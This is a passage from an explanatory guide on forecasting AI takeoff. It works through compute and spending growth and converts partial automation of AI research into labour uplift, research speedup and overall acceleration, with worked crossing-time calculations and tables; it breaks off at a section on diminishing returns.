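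A lab can also get a one-time gain by growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI considers a case where the two leading labs hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five, after which they can grow only as fast as the total. The leading labs are already growing this way. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

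A single jump in the size of a training run has the same effect. Todd suggests this as one explanation for the unusual strength of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which cost users about five times as much as the previous model and so may be about five times as large, a jump of 0.7 OOMs. A lab that scales up this much at once has used next year's growth early, and a forecaster who mistakes the jump for a trend will underestimate the crossing time.

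### How long spending can keep growing

Assuming a constant growth rate also means assuming that someone can afford the spending it requires. Epoch AI projected in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that hyperscalers' capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this spending was on track to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, growth would depend on cash reserves, borrowing or new investors.

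Total AI capital spending is already close to 1% of world output. Four more years of 70% growth would multiply it by 8, to about 8% of world output. Epoch AI judges that once the leading labs have no more room to gain share, they could keep growing 4x a year only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically. The baseline excludes that speedup by definition, because it would result from AI automation.

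Davidson assumed spending on a single training run could rise to a cap of about 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion. Cotra had been more cautious, assuming spending would grow only 3% a year once a run cost about $200 billion.

If spending stopped growing, labs would still add chips every year, and each generation would be better than the last. In the long run, though, compute would grow only as fast as FLOP per dollar, at 0.17 OOMs a year. Software would add 0.48, for a total of 0.65 OOMs a year, so a 4 OOM gap would take a little over 6 years to close. It would probably take longer, because some software gains depend on bigger runs.

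### Mistakes that inflate the total

The easiest mistake is to count the same growth twice. Epoch AI reports that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5 times a year, or 0.54 OOMs. This figure already includes both the rise in world spending and the rise in the share. Adding 0.17 for better chips gives 0.71 OOMs, which matches the growth in training compute. Adding another 0.30 for the rising share would raise growth from compute alone to about 1.0 OOMs a year. With 0.48 from software, the 4 OOM crossing would then take 2.7 years instead of 3.4. Adding growth in FLOP per dollar to growth in chip sales also counts the same growth twice, since those sales are measured in computing power.

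Another mistake is to use the falling cost of running AI as a measure of better training, since the two can change at different rates. Epoch AI, in *Data Insights*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew by a factor of 2.6. The extra factor of about 1.8 lets companies serve more users or run more copies of a system, but it doesn't measure how much compute the next system will take to train. *The Price of Progress* also bases its estimate on the cost of running models, so it deserves less weight here than a measurement of training.

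The hardest mistake to avoid is using very recent growth as the baseline. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that AI was already making overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If effective compute grew by 1.2 OOMs in a year with that much help, the baseline was 1.0 OOMs per year. Starting from 1.2 OOMs and then multiplying by a speedup for AI's help counts that help twice.

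Growth during 2026 is an especially risky baseline. Anthropic's models improved unusually fast in the spring, and OpenAI's data show a sharper break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Such a sudden acceleration shouldn't be treated as baseline growth, whatever caused it. Loss is also an incomplete measure because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It is safer to use rates measured over several years, most of them before AI could do much research.

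### The worked case

The worked case has a gap of 4 OOMs and baseline growth of 1 OOM a year, half from software and half from compute. At constant speed the crossing takes 4 years.

Software and compute each contribute a factor of about 3.2 a year to baseline growth in effective compute. The software rate is close to the middle estimates and well below Epoch AI's best guess. The compute rate is slower than that of the largest runs, which grow 5 times a year, and slightly faster than that of the world's stock of AI compute, which tripled in 2025. The split matters because AI that helps with research speeds up software long before it speeds up the building of chip factories and data centres.

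Over four years, the compute half needs 2 OOMs. Better chips supply 4 × 0.17 = 0.7 OOMs. If the largest run's share of the world's chips grows 10-fold, that supplies another 1 OOM, and spending on chips only needs to double in four years to cover the remaining 0.3, which the industry could easily manage. If the share can't rise at all, spending has to grow about 20-fold. The worked case therefore assumes that the largest run can still take a much bigger share.

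Other gaps and growth rates give these crossing times:

| Width of the gap | 0.5 OOMs a year | 1 OOM a year | 1.5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2 years | 1 year | 8 months |
| 2 OOMs | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year 4 months |
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years 8 months |
| 8 OOMs | 16 years | 8 years | 5 years 4 months |

The speed in the left-hand column is close to Davidson's average for 2023. The speed in the right-hand column would require software to improve about 6-fold a year on top of the recent 5-fold growth in compute.

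The bottom row is the least realistic, because the table doesn't account for growth running out. At 1 OOM a year, an 8 OOM gap needs 4 OOMs of physical compute over eight years. Better chips would supply about 1.4 OOMs and growth in the share perhaps 1, leaving 1.6 for spending. Spending would therefore have to rise about 40-fold, from roughly $1 trillion a year to about $40 trillion, or 40% of today's world output. Without help from AI, a gap that wide would take longer than 8 years to cross.

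## Convert partial automation into a research speedup

Adding AI's help with research to the baseline means turning the share of research tasks that AI can do into a growth rate. That takes three conversions:

share of tasks automated → labour uplift → research speedup → overall acceleration

Labour uplift is how many times faster human researchers would have to work, without AI, to match what they get done with it. Research speedup is how many times faster algorithms improve, and overall acceleration is how many times faster effective compute grows. In the worked example, a labour uplift of 9 gives an overall acceleration of 2, so confusing the two produces an error of more than a factor of four.

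### From a share of tasks to labour uplift

Davidson borrows the standard economic model of automation, in which a lab has to get many different tasks done and AI takes over some of them. Suppose 100 researchers are spread evenly over ten tasks, with ten people on each. If AI takes over five tasks, the lab can put twenty people on each of the other five. AI has to keep pace with these larger teams, since otherwise the lab would still need people on its five tasks. Every task now gets twice as much work as before, so output doubles. If x is the share of tasks that AI automates, the general rule is

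minimum uplift = 1 / (1 − x)

This assumes that people can switch tasks immediately. Davidson admits that the model leaves out the time this takes, and an engineer who no longer has to debug code may not be good at designing experiments.

The lab can also run far more copies of an AI system than it has researchers, so the automated tasks may get much more than twice the work. How much that helps depends on whether plenty of work on one task can make up for too little on another. Economists describe this with a parameter called rho:

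output = (average over all tasks of (work on the task)^rho)^(1/rho)

If rho is 1, this is an ordinary average, and extra code fully makes up for missing ideas. As rho falls below zero, the bottleneck tightens because output depends more on the tasks that get the least work. At minus infinity, output depends only on the task that gets the least.

The formula also gives the most that unlimited AI labour could achieve. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average. That leaves a share 1 − x of the tasks, each with 1 / (1 − x) times as much human work as before. Putting these into the formula gives

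maximum uplift = 1 / (1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−rho))

Davidson's best guess for rho is −0.5, so 1/(−rho) is 2, the exponent is 3, and the maximum is the cube of the minimum. The middle columns of this table use the same formula with limited AI labour, where AI gets 10 or 100 times as much done on each automated task as people do on each remaining one.

| Share automated | Minimum | AI does 10 times as much per task | AI does 100 times as much per task | Unlimited AI labour |
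|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 17 | 38 | 64 |

Even unlimited AI labour gives a limited speedup, because research still has to wait for the work that people do. If AI wrote and debugged all of a lab's code instantly, while people still decided which experiments to run and what the results meant, the lab would benefit a lot at first because nobody would wait for code. After that, more code would add almost nothing, because the lab would be waiting for people to make those decisions. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some kinds of work become cheap, the others make up a growing share of the total cost.

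The gains also rise steeply as automation approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 75% halves the work left to people, which doubles the minimum and multiplies the maximum by 8. A mistake of a few percentage points matters little at 20% but a lot at 90%, where each point is a tenth of the remaining human work.

### How much AI labour the maximum takes

The uplifts in the right-hand column of the table require a very large number of AI researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the same maximum and adds that a lab's research capacity can't exceed its human researchers plus its AI labour, counted in researcher-equivalents. A lab with 1,000 researchers and AI labour worth another 3,000 gets an uplift of at most 4, even if its AI could perform 90% of the tasks, because it doesn't have the chips to run more AI.

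The same calculation gives the amount of AI labor needed for the middle columns. If AI has automated 75% of tasks, it covers three times as many tasks as people do. For AI to do 10 times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, the lab needs 30 researcher-equivalents of AI for every person. For 100 times as much, it needs 300.

Davidson expected AI labour to be plentiful, and assumed that labs would soon devote about 20% of the world's AI compute to running AI on software research. Labs seem to be moving this way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). But that share may have started out tiny, and nobody outside the labs knows how large it is now. For a lab in the early part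 of the gap, an uplift between the minimum and the 10-times column seems the safest guess.

### How strong the bottleneck is

Davidson calls the evidence for rho only weakly relevant because it comes from other parts of the economy. Most other modellers assume a tighter bottleneck. Tadepalli uses about −0.64, the value in Epoch AI's *GATE*, and reports that calibrated models of AI and growth use values between −1 and −0.5. The AI Futures Project uses about −2. Thomas Kwa's METR model allows no substitution at all, which Kwa describes as deliberately conservative. The maximum uplift then equals the minimum, as in Amdahl's law. Kwa's estimate that AI had automated 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 therefore implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

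| Bottleneck | Exponent | Maximum at 20% | Maximum at 50% | Maximum at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution (METR) | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| rho = −2 (AI Futures Project) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| rho = −1 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 16 |
| rho = −0.64 (Tadepalli) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 35 |
| rho = −0.5 (Davidson) | 3 | 1.95 | 8 | 64 |

AI research itself now provides some direct evidence. Kwa (2026), in a July note about Anthropic, starts from the company's report that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and no amount of code could make up for a shortage of other work, sensible researchers would have spent the time they saved on that other work and produced at most twice as much code. Even with a weaker bottleneck, at a rho of about −2.3, the eightfold rise would mean that AI made coding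 114 times as fast and that researchers now spent only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that rho is at least −1, which makes the exponent at least 2.

The argument assumes that researchers divide their time to make the most progress. If they write extra code because it's fun, or because managers count it, the eightfold rise is much weaker evidence about rho. The argument also compares coding with everything else, while rho in Davidson's model applies to every pair of tasks. An exponent between 1.5 and 3 is about as precise as the evidence allows.

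### From labour uplift to research speedup

Researchers also need experiment compute, the chips they use to test ideas. If they work four times as fast on the same chips, each idea gets a quarter as much computing time. They can partly make up for this by running smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully, but their research won't go four times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt works out the loss in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026. If people worked X times as fast *and* had X times the experiment compute, research would go X times as fast. The simplest formula with this property multiplies the two inputs, with exponents that add up to 1:

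research speedup = (labour uplift)^a × (change in experiment compute)^(1 − a)

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. Greenblatt sets a at 0.55, so a labour uplift of 4 with unchanged compute makes research 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast. The worked case uses 0.5, so the research speedup is the square root of the labour uplift, or 2 in this example.

No one has a good measurement of a. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would turn an uplift of 4 into a speedup of 1.5 or 2.6, respectively. Kwa's METR model uses lower values for labour's share, between 0.12 and 0.35, partly because Kwa treats the time AI frees up as if the lab had hired more people. Ten times as many researchers get less done than the original researchers working ten times as fast, because the extra people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

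The formula also puts no upper limit on research speed, so it implies that research could go arbitrarily fast on a single chip, given enough researchers. Greenblatt trusts it for increases of less than about 30-fold in either input. The historical data don't settle whether the two inputs combine this way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, found that compute and labour could easily replace each other under one way of setting up the estimate but not under another.

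The change in experiment compute means the change *compared with baseline*, because the baseline rate of software progress already reflects the chips labs add every year. Kwa calculates that if compute grew 8-fold in two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast. AI's help accounts for a factor of 2, and the extra chips account for the remaining factor of 2.55, which is 8^0.45. Using 5.1 as the research speedup would therefore count the growth in compute twice.

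Running AI researchers also uses chips that could run experiments. If a lab moves a fifth of its experiment compute to AI researchers, the second term is 0.8^0.5 = 0.89, which slows research by about 11%. This loss is small compared with the gain from a large labour uplift, but it would cancel the gain from an uplift of 1.25, which on its own makes research 1.12 times as fast.

### From research speedup to overall acceleration

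A research speedup raises only the software part of growth in effective compute. If software supplies a share s of baseline growth, then

overall acceleration = s × research speedup + (1 − s)

In the worked case s is 0.5, and software and compute each supply 0.5 OOMs of growth a year. If research goes three times as fast, software supplies 1.5 OOMs a year and compute still supplies 0.5, so total growth doubles from 1 to 2 OOMs a year. If research speed rises with the square root of labour, that threefold speedup takes a labour uplift of 3² = 9.

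A given labour uplift produces more acceleration under Greenblatt's figures, because software supplies about two thirds of the growth and labour has slightly more weight. A labour uplift of 4 gives a research speedup of 2.15 and an overall acceleration of 1.75, and an uplift of about 5.3 doubles overall growth. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's model needs an uplift of about 8 to do the same.

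Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs the same calculation backwards to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. She starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that AI was probably the main reason capabilities there were still improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For that to be true, software progress would have to be roughly 2 to 3 times as fast, and squaring that gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Cotra thinks today's figure might be nearer 10, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster.

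To show how large an uplift of 10 is, Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Researchers would think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast, but their experiments would run no faster.

The three conversions give the following ranges for the worked case. The low end of each range is the minimum uplift, and the high end is the uplift assuming unlimited AI labour and Davidson's rho.

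| Share of research tasks automated | Labour uplift | Research speedup | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 to 1.95 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.06 to 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.7 to 4.6 | 1.3 to 2.2 | 1.15 to 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 to 8 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| 75% | 4 to 64 | 2 to 8 | 1.5 to 4.5 |

Overall growth doubles at an uplift of 9, which AI reaches when it has automated between 52% and 89% of research tasks, depending on how much AI labour the lab can run. If AI does 40% of research tasks at the start of the gap, as Davidson thought it might, effective compute would then grow by 1.15 to 1.6 OOMs a year, compared with 1 OOM a year at baseline.

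The high end for 75% automation, an 8-fold speedup, is probably too high. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a median estimate that software progress would be 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024 once AI had automated *all* AI research, with a range of 2 to 32. That much speedup seems unlikely while people still do a quarter of the work, unless the true figure for full automation is near the top of Forethought's range.

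The formulas don't work at 100% automation, because 1 − x is zero and the uplift is infinite. With no human tasks left, research speed depends on how much AI labour the lab can run and how much experiment compute it has. Forethought's estimates are a better guide here. In the worked case, their median would make effective compute grow 4.5 times as fast as baseline.

### Better chips and a richer economy

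AI can also speed up growth in physical compute, by helping engineers design better chips and by making the economy richer, so that companies can spend more on chips. Davidson models both effects, using the same formulas for hardware research as for software research. AI's help multiplies the effect of bigger budgets. If rising budgets double the work going into hardware research and AI doubles what each researcher gets done, total research input quadruples.

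Doubling the growth of FLOP per dollar would add only 0.17 OOMs a year to the worked case's 1, while doubling the speed of software research would add 0.5. Better chip designs also take time to reach buyers, since chipmakers sometimes have to upgrade a factory or build a new one first. Physical equipment limits the speedup too. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs working with today's equipment could make hardware research about 100 times as fast. That guess assumes all cognitive work is automated, so the gain would be far smaller near the start of the gap.

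A richer economy would have an even smaller effect. If AI raised the growth of world output from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run in Davidson's model would grow 4 percentage points faster, which adds less than 0.02 OOMs a year. World output would have to grow at rates no country has ever sustained for this to matter much to a crossing of a few years. Davidson guesses that even unlimited AGIs would raise output only about 6-fold without more machines and equipment.

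AI companies' own revenue is a faster route. A better model brings in more customers, and the lab spends the money on chips for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of such a loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. As an invented example, suppose a 1% more capable model brings in 0.5% more revenue, the lab spends all of it on chips, and 1% more chips make the next model 0.4% more capable. A 1% improvement in one model then leads to a 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2% improvement in the next. Because the strengths are multiplied, one weak link can make a long loop weak. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic loops out of their main calibration because the larger ones work more slowly than research does.

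Another reason the worked case leaves them out is that some of the recent growth in chip spending already comes from AI revenue or from investors who expect it. Adding a separate boost for revenue would count that part twice.

### Misread uplift figures

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes, but this figure doesn't convert directly into a speedup. Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, not ten times, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much. The formulas give a similar result. If coding is half of a researcher's work, automating 90% of it automates 45% of the job, and the minimum uplift is 1 / 0.55 = 1.8. Even that is probably too high, because people still have to explain what they want and check what they get.

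Kwa makes the same correction for the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else, the labour uplift is 8^0.5 = 2.8. Applying Greenblatt's exponent gives a research speedup of 1.8. In the worked case, effective compute would then grow about 40% faster.

The estimate of 2.8 hardly depends on bottleneck strength. Researchers move away from coding when the bottleneck is tight, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for code output to rise eightfold, whereas a much smaller speedup is enough when the bottleneck is loose and they spend more time coding. The two effects nearly cancel when output rises about eightfold, and Kwa gets an uplift between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions.

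However, a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2022. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's code by the same factor, code output rose only 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to about 2 once Kwa also allows for AI helping most with low-stakes code. But if AI also makes the rest of research 1.3 times as fast, the original uplift of 2.8 rises to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

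Survey figures need just as much care, because "four times as productive" can mean several things. It might mean that this week's work would have taken four weeks without AI, but much of that is work people would otherwise have skipped, such as a polished dashboard that nobody needed. It might mean that AI helps as much as quadrupling the staff. Or it might mean that AI helps as much as making everybody work four times as fast, which is the only one of these meanings that gives a labour uplift of 4. A forecaster who can't tell which meaning people had in mind shouldn't put their answer into the formula.

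The results of the second and third conversions also get confused. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of *overall* progress, and Kwa guesses that an uplift of about 3.5 would reach it. But 3.5^0.55 is 2, which is a doubling of research speed only. That doubling would make overall growth 1.5 times as fast in the worked case, and about 1.7 times as fast with Greenblatt's share for software. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3 on Greenblatt's figures and 9 in the worked case.

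Anthropic's conversion was far more cautious. Its staff reported a productivity uplift of about 4 from Claude Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40. Greenblatt doubts this, and the square-root rule would turn an uplift of 40 into an overall acceleration of 3.7. But 40 is right if software supplies half of growth and a is 0.3, the bottom of Greenblatt's plausible range. It is also sensible if the 4 that staff reported wasn't a true labour uplift. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether the company gives compute more weight than Greenblatt does or discounts its survey results.

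## Recalculate the crossing time with the speedup fed back

At constant speed, the crossing time is the gap divided by the speed. Once AI's help feeds back into research, effective compute grows much faster at the end of the gap than at the start, so there is no obvious single speed to divide by. You can instead cut the gap into slices so thin that the speed hardly changes within each one, divide each slice by its own speed, and add up the times.

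### The speed at each point

The worked case needs a rule that gives the speed anywhere in the gap. Suppose AI does 20% of research tasks at the start, and its share rises in a straight line to 100% over the 4 OOMs. The human share, meaning the part that people still do, then falls from 0.8 to 0, losing 0.2 with each OOM. Only the software half of growth speeds up, so

speed in OOMs a year = 0.5 + 0.5 / (human share)^k

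The exponent k sets how strongly automation speeds up research. Research speeds up by the minimum labour uplift when k = 1, and by the cube of that uplift when k = 3, which is Davidson's maximum for unlimited AI labour.

Both values of k apply the whole labour uplift to research, as if researchers never had to wait for chips. With scarce chips, the square-root rule would halve k to 0.5 and 1.5, and the crossing would take 2.9 and 1.6 years respectively. So k = 1 is a reasonable middle value even if chips are scarce, while k = 3 is an upper bound on the effect of the feedback.

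### Adding up the slices

The table illustrates the method with four slices of 1 OOM each and k = 1. The speed rises within each slice, so the table gives the time at the slice's starting speed, which is too long, and at its final speed, which is too short.

| Slice | Human share | Speed at start | Years at that speed | Speed at end | Years at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OOM | 0.8 to 0.6 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
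| Second OOM | 0.6 to 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| Third OOM | 0.4 to 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Fourth OOM | 0.2 to 0 | 3 | 0.33 | no limit | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.54 | | 1.65 |

The true time is somewhere between 1.65 and 2.54 years. Slices half as thick narrow the range to between 1.89 and 2.34, and slices of a tenth of an OOM narrow it to between 2.08 and 2.17. As the slices get thinner, both totals close in on 2.12 years. Mathematicians write the result of this process as an integral:

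crossing time = ∫ (1 / speed) dp, from p = 0 to p = 4

Here p is the number of OOMs crossed so far, dp is the width of one very thin slice, and the long S means "sum". The term 1 / speed is the number of years per OOM at that point, like a runner's pace in minutes per mile.

The crossing time can also be estimated without slices, by dividing the whole gap by an average speed. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, do this with a guess of 1.3 OOMs a year, which gives about 3 years for a gap of 3.5 OOMs. This works if the average is right, but averaging the speeds of the slices gives a figure that is too high. With k = 3, the speeds at the start of the four slices are 1.5, 2.8, 8.3 and 63 OOMs a year. Their average is 19, which would put the crossing at two and a half months, while dividing each slice by its own speed gives 14 months. Most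 of that average comes from the 63, which applies to a slice that takes less than a week. Similarly, a driver who covers half the distance at 30 miles an hour and half at 90 averages 45, not 60.

### Davidson's toy model

In Davidson's full model, AI's help shortens the crossing by a factor of about 2.5. A model simple enough to solve by hand, in a footnote on Open Philanthropy's original page for the report, gives the same figure.

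The share of tasks that people still do, x, falls from 1 to 0 as AI automates them. Without AI's help, x falls at a constant rate of 1 and reaches 0 after one unit of time. With AI's help, x falls at a rate of 1/x, which is 1 at the start, 2 when people still do half the tasks, and 10 when they do a tenth.

The time per unit of distance is therefore x. On a graph against position, that time falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, and the total time is the area under the line. The area is a triangle 1 wide and 1 high, or one half, so the journey takes half a second instead of one.

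Davidson's gap starts at 20% automation, so only the last 0.8 of the line counts. The triangle is now 0.8 wide and 0.8 high, so its area, which is the crossing time, is 0.32 seconds. At constant speed the same stretch takes 0.8 seconds, which is 2.5 times as long.

For other values of k, the time per unit is x^k, and the area under that curve is 1/(k + 1). So if all growth speeds up and automation runs from 0 to 100%, the crossing time falls by a factor of k + 1, which is 2 for k = 1 and 4 for k = 3. Starting at 20% leaves out the slowest part and raises the factor to (k + 1) / 0.8^k, which is 2.5 for k = 1 and 7.8 for k = 3.

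Davidson calls the toy model's match with the full model striking, but it only weakly confirms the toy model, because two differences between the models happen to roughly cancel. The full model allows automation to have a stronger effect than k = 1, but it also includes several factors that slow progress, which the toy model leaves out.

### The worked case solved

The toy model speeds up all growth, whereas in the worked case physical compute keeps adding 0.5 OOMs a year however clever the AI gets. With k = 1 and a human share of h, each OOM takes 2h / (1 + h) years, and the slices add up to an exact formula:

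crossing time = 10 × (0.8 − ln 1.8) = 2.12 years

"ln" is the natural logarithm. The 10 is the 2 from the fraction multiplied by 5, the number of OOMs it would take the human share to fall from 1 to 0. The formula for k = 3 is messier, so it is easier to use a spreadsheet with a few hundred slices, which gives 0.80 years, or a little under ten months.

| Width of the gap | Constant speed | k = 1 | k = 3 |
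|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1 year | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 OOMs | 2 years | 1.1 years | 5 months |
| 4 OOMs | 4 years | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 8 OOMs | 8 years | 4.2 years | 1.6 years |

For a given k, the feedback shortens the crossing time in every row by the same factor, about 1.9 for k = 1 and 5 for k = 3, because the speed depends only on the automated share and not on how many OOMs it took to reach that share. A 4 OOM gap therefore shrinks from years to months only near the top of the range for k, and still takes about two years with k = 1.

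If AI sped up growth in physical compute as much as software, the crossing time would fall from 4 years to 1.6 years with k = 1 and 0.5 years with k = 3. Because physical compute grows at a constant pace instead, the crossing takes about six months longer with k = 1 and three and a half months longer with k = 3.

The results also imply a lot of software progress. At constant speed, software and compute each supply 2 of the 4 OOMs. With k = 1, compute has time to supply only 1.1, so software has to supply 2.9. With k = 3, compute supplies 0.4 and software 3.6, so algorithms become about 4,000 times as efficient in ten months with only about 2.5 times the compute. Gains that large may be possible, since Forethought guesses that 6 to 16 OOMs of software gains would remain after AI had automated AI research. But some past gains only showed up in bigger training runs, and in this scenario the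 runs grow little.

### Where the time goes

| Stretch | AI's share of research tasks | Constant speed | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OOM | 20% to 40% | 12 months | 9.9 months | 6.2 months |
| Second OOM | 40% to 60% | 12 months | 8.0 months | 2.7 months |
| Third OOM | 60% to 80% | 12 months | 5.5 months | 3 weeks |
| Fourth OOM | 80% to 100% | 12 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 days |

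The first OOM takes 0.82 years of the 2.1-year total with k = 1, and 0.51 years of the 0.8-year total with k = 3. A forecaster can therefore improve the estimate most by studying how much AI helps when it does 20% to 40% of research, since how much it helps at 90% automation makes much less difference.

In the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that automating 20% of AI research makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Both guesses fit a k of about 1.2, which gives a crossing time of 1.9 years. Davidson's figures for the early part of the gap are therefore much closer to the slow case than to the fast one.

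Another reason to expect a slow start is that the baseline already includes labs hiring more researchers every year. In the simplest version of the model in the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI must automate about 25% of tasks before it adds more to the growth of research effort than hiring does. Davidson guesses that bottlenecks would raise this threshold to about 35%.

The starting share matters for the same reason. If AI already does 40% of research when the gap begins, and the human share falls from 0.6 to 0 over the same 4 OOMs, the crossing takes 1.7 years for k = 1 and under five months for k = 3, which is half the estimate with the lower starting share.

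### A last OOM in a day and a half

The bottom-right cell of that table can't be right, because it fits a year of baseline progress into a day and a half. The formula makes research 125 times as fast when people still do a fifth of the tasks, and infinitely fast when they do none.

Faster thinking doesn't much shorten the wait for training runs or test results. The largest training runs last months, even when a lab already has a better algorithm. Davidson lists the need to repeat months-long training runs, along with the cost of experiments, among the things that could hold up progress around AGI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it also takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

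A simple fix is to cap the research speedup. With a cap of 8, Forethought's median for full automation, effective compute never grows faster than 4.5 OOMs a year. With k = 1, the crossing time rises only from 2.1 years to 2.2, because the formula doesn't reach the cap until AI does 87.5% of the work. With k = 3, it reaches the cap at 50% automation, and the crossing time rises from 0.8 years to 1.2, or to 0.9 with a cap of 32, the top of Forethought's range. So the formula's absurd speedups near full automation barely change the slow estimate, but the fast estimate depends on speeds that nobody has good reason to expect.

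Another approach is to choose a speedup that stays finite. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the stretch from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts. Over that stretch, research with the same compute steadily accelerates to ten times its starting speed. Research capacity also doubles every year as labs add chips. At full speed, the crossing takes 18 months. Without the tenfold gain from better AI, the same formula gives 30 months.

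In this model, too, progress is slowest at the start, but the ending is more believable. The first quarter of the distance takes 11 of the 18 months, and the last quarter takes about one month.

### What the calculation assumes

The sum treats new AI as useful the moment effective compute reaches the necessary level, but a lab first has to train the system, test it and change how its researchers work. Davidson's full model also omits this delay. Davidson expects it to be short in AI research, because labs use the AI themselves and don't have to win over regulators or wary customers. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters in the first OOM, when AI's abilities change slowly, but with k = 3 it is longer than the entire last OOM.

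The sum also assumes that each improvement is as easy to find as the one before. Davidson warns in a footnote that the speedup from automation fades as researchers use up the easier ideas. If so, the calculation is roughly right for a very narrow gap but may greatly underestimate the time to cross a wide one, so the 1 OOM row of the table of widths is more reliable than the 8 OOM row. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is getting stronger but is still too weak to keep AI progress accelerating if labs stopped adding people and chips.

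Finally, the calculation assumes that automation proceeds in a straight line. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls its own method of interpolating between known points "pretty hacky", and describes the distribution of tasks over effective compute as hugely important and uncertain.

Suppose AI instead goes from 20% to 99% of research tasks over the same 4 OOMs along an S-shaped curve like the one in Kwa's METR model. AI then passes 50% after 0.9 OOMs instead of 1.5, and with k = 1 the crossing takes 1.5 years instead of 2.1. Kwa's inputs imply a gap of 3.9 to 10.9 OOMs, which would take 3.9 to 10.9 years at baseline speed but 1.4 to 4.0 years with the feedback. Getting from 99% to 99.9% would take years at baseline speed but less than two weeks with the feedback. The curve's long tail therefore barely affects the forecast if the speedup formula holds all the way to full automation, but matters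 a great deal if it doesn't.

If jobs are hard to automate partially, AI might instead stay at 20% of research tasks until the end of the gap and then automate the rest all at once. Research would run at its initial speedup until then, so the crossing would take 3.6 years with k = 1 and 2.7 years with k = 3. The k = 3 figure is more than three times the ten months it would take with steady automation, for the same gap and baseline.

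## Correct for diminishing returns, scarce experiment compute and delays

When the feedback from AI's help with research is included, the worked case takes 2.1 years if AI only replaces people on the tasks it takes over (k = 1), and ten months if the lab has unlimited AI labour (k = 3). Both figures assume that research effort turns into better algorithms as easily at the end of the gap as at the start. In practice, improvements get harder to find, experiments need chips, and new systems take time to train and deploy.

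### Ideas get harder to find

Tadepalli writes that AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, which a lab can do only once, and correcting the balance between model size and training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point to the same pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a steady rate of progress has taken more and more research labour.

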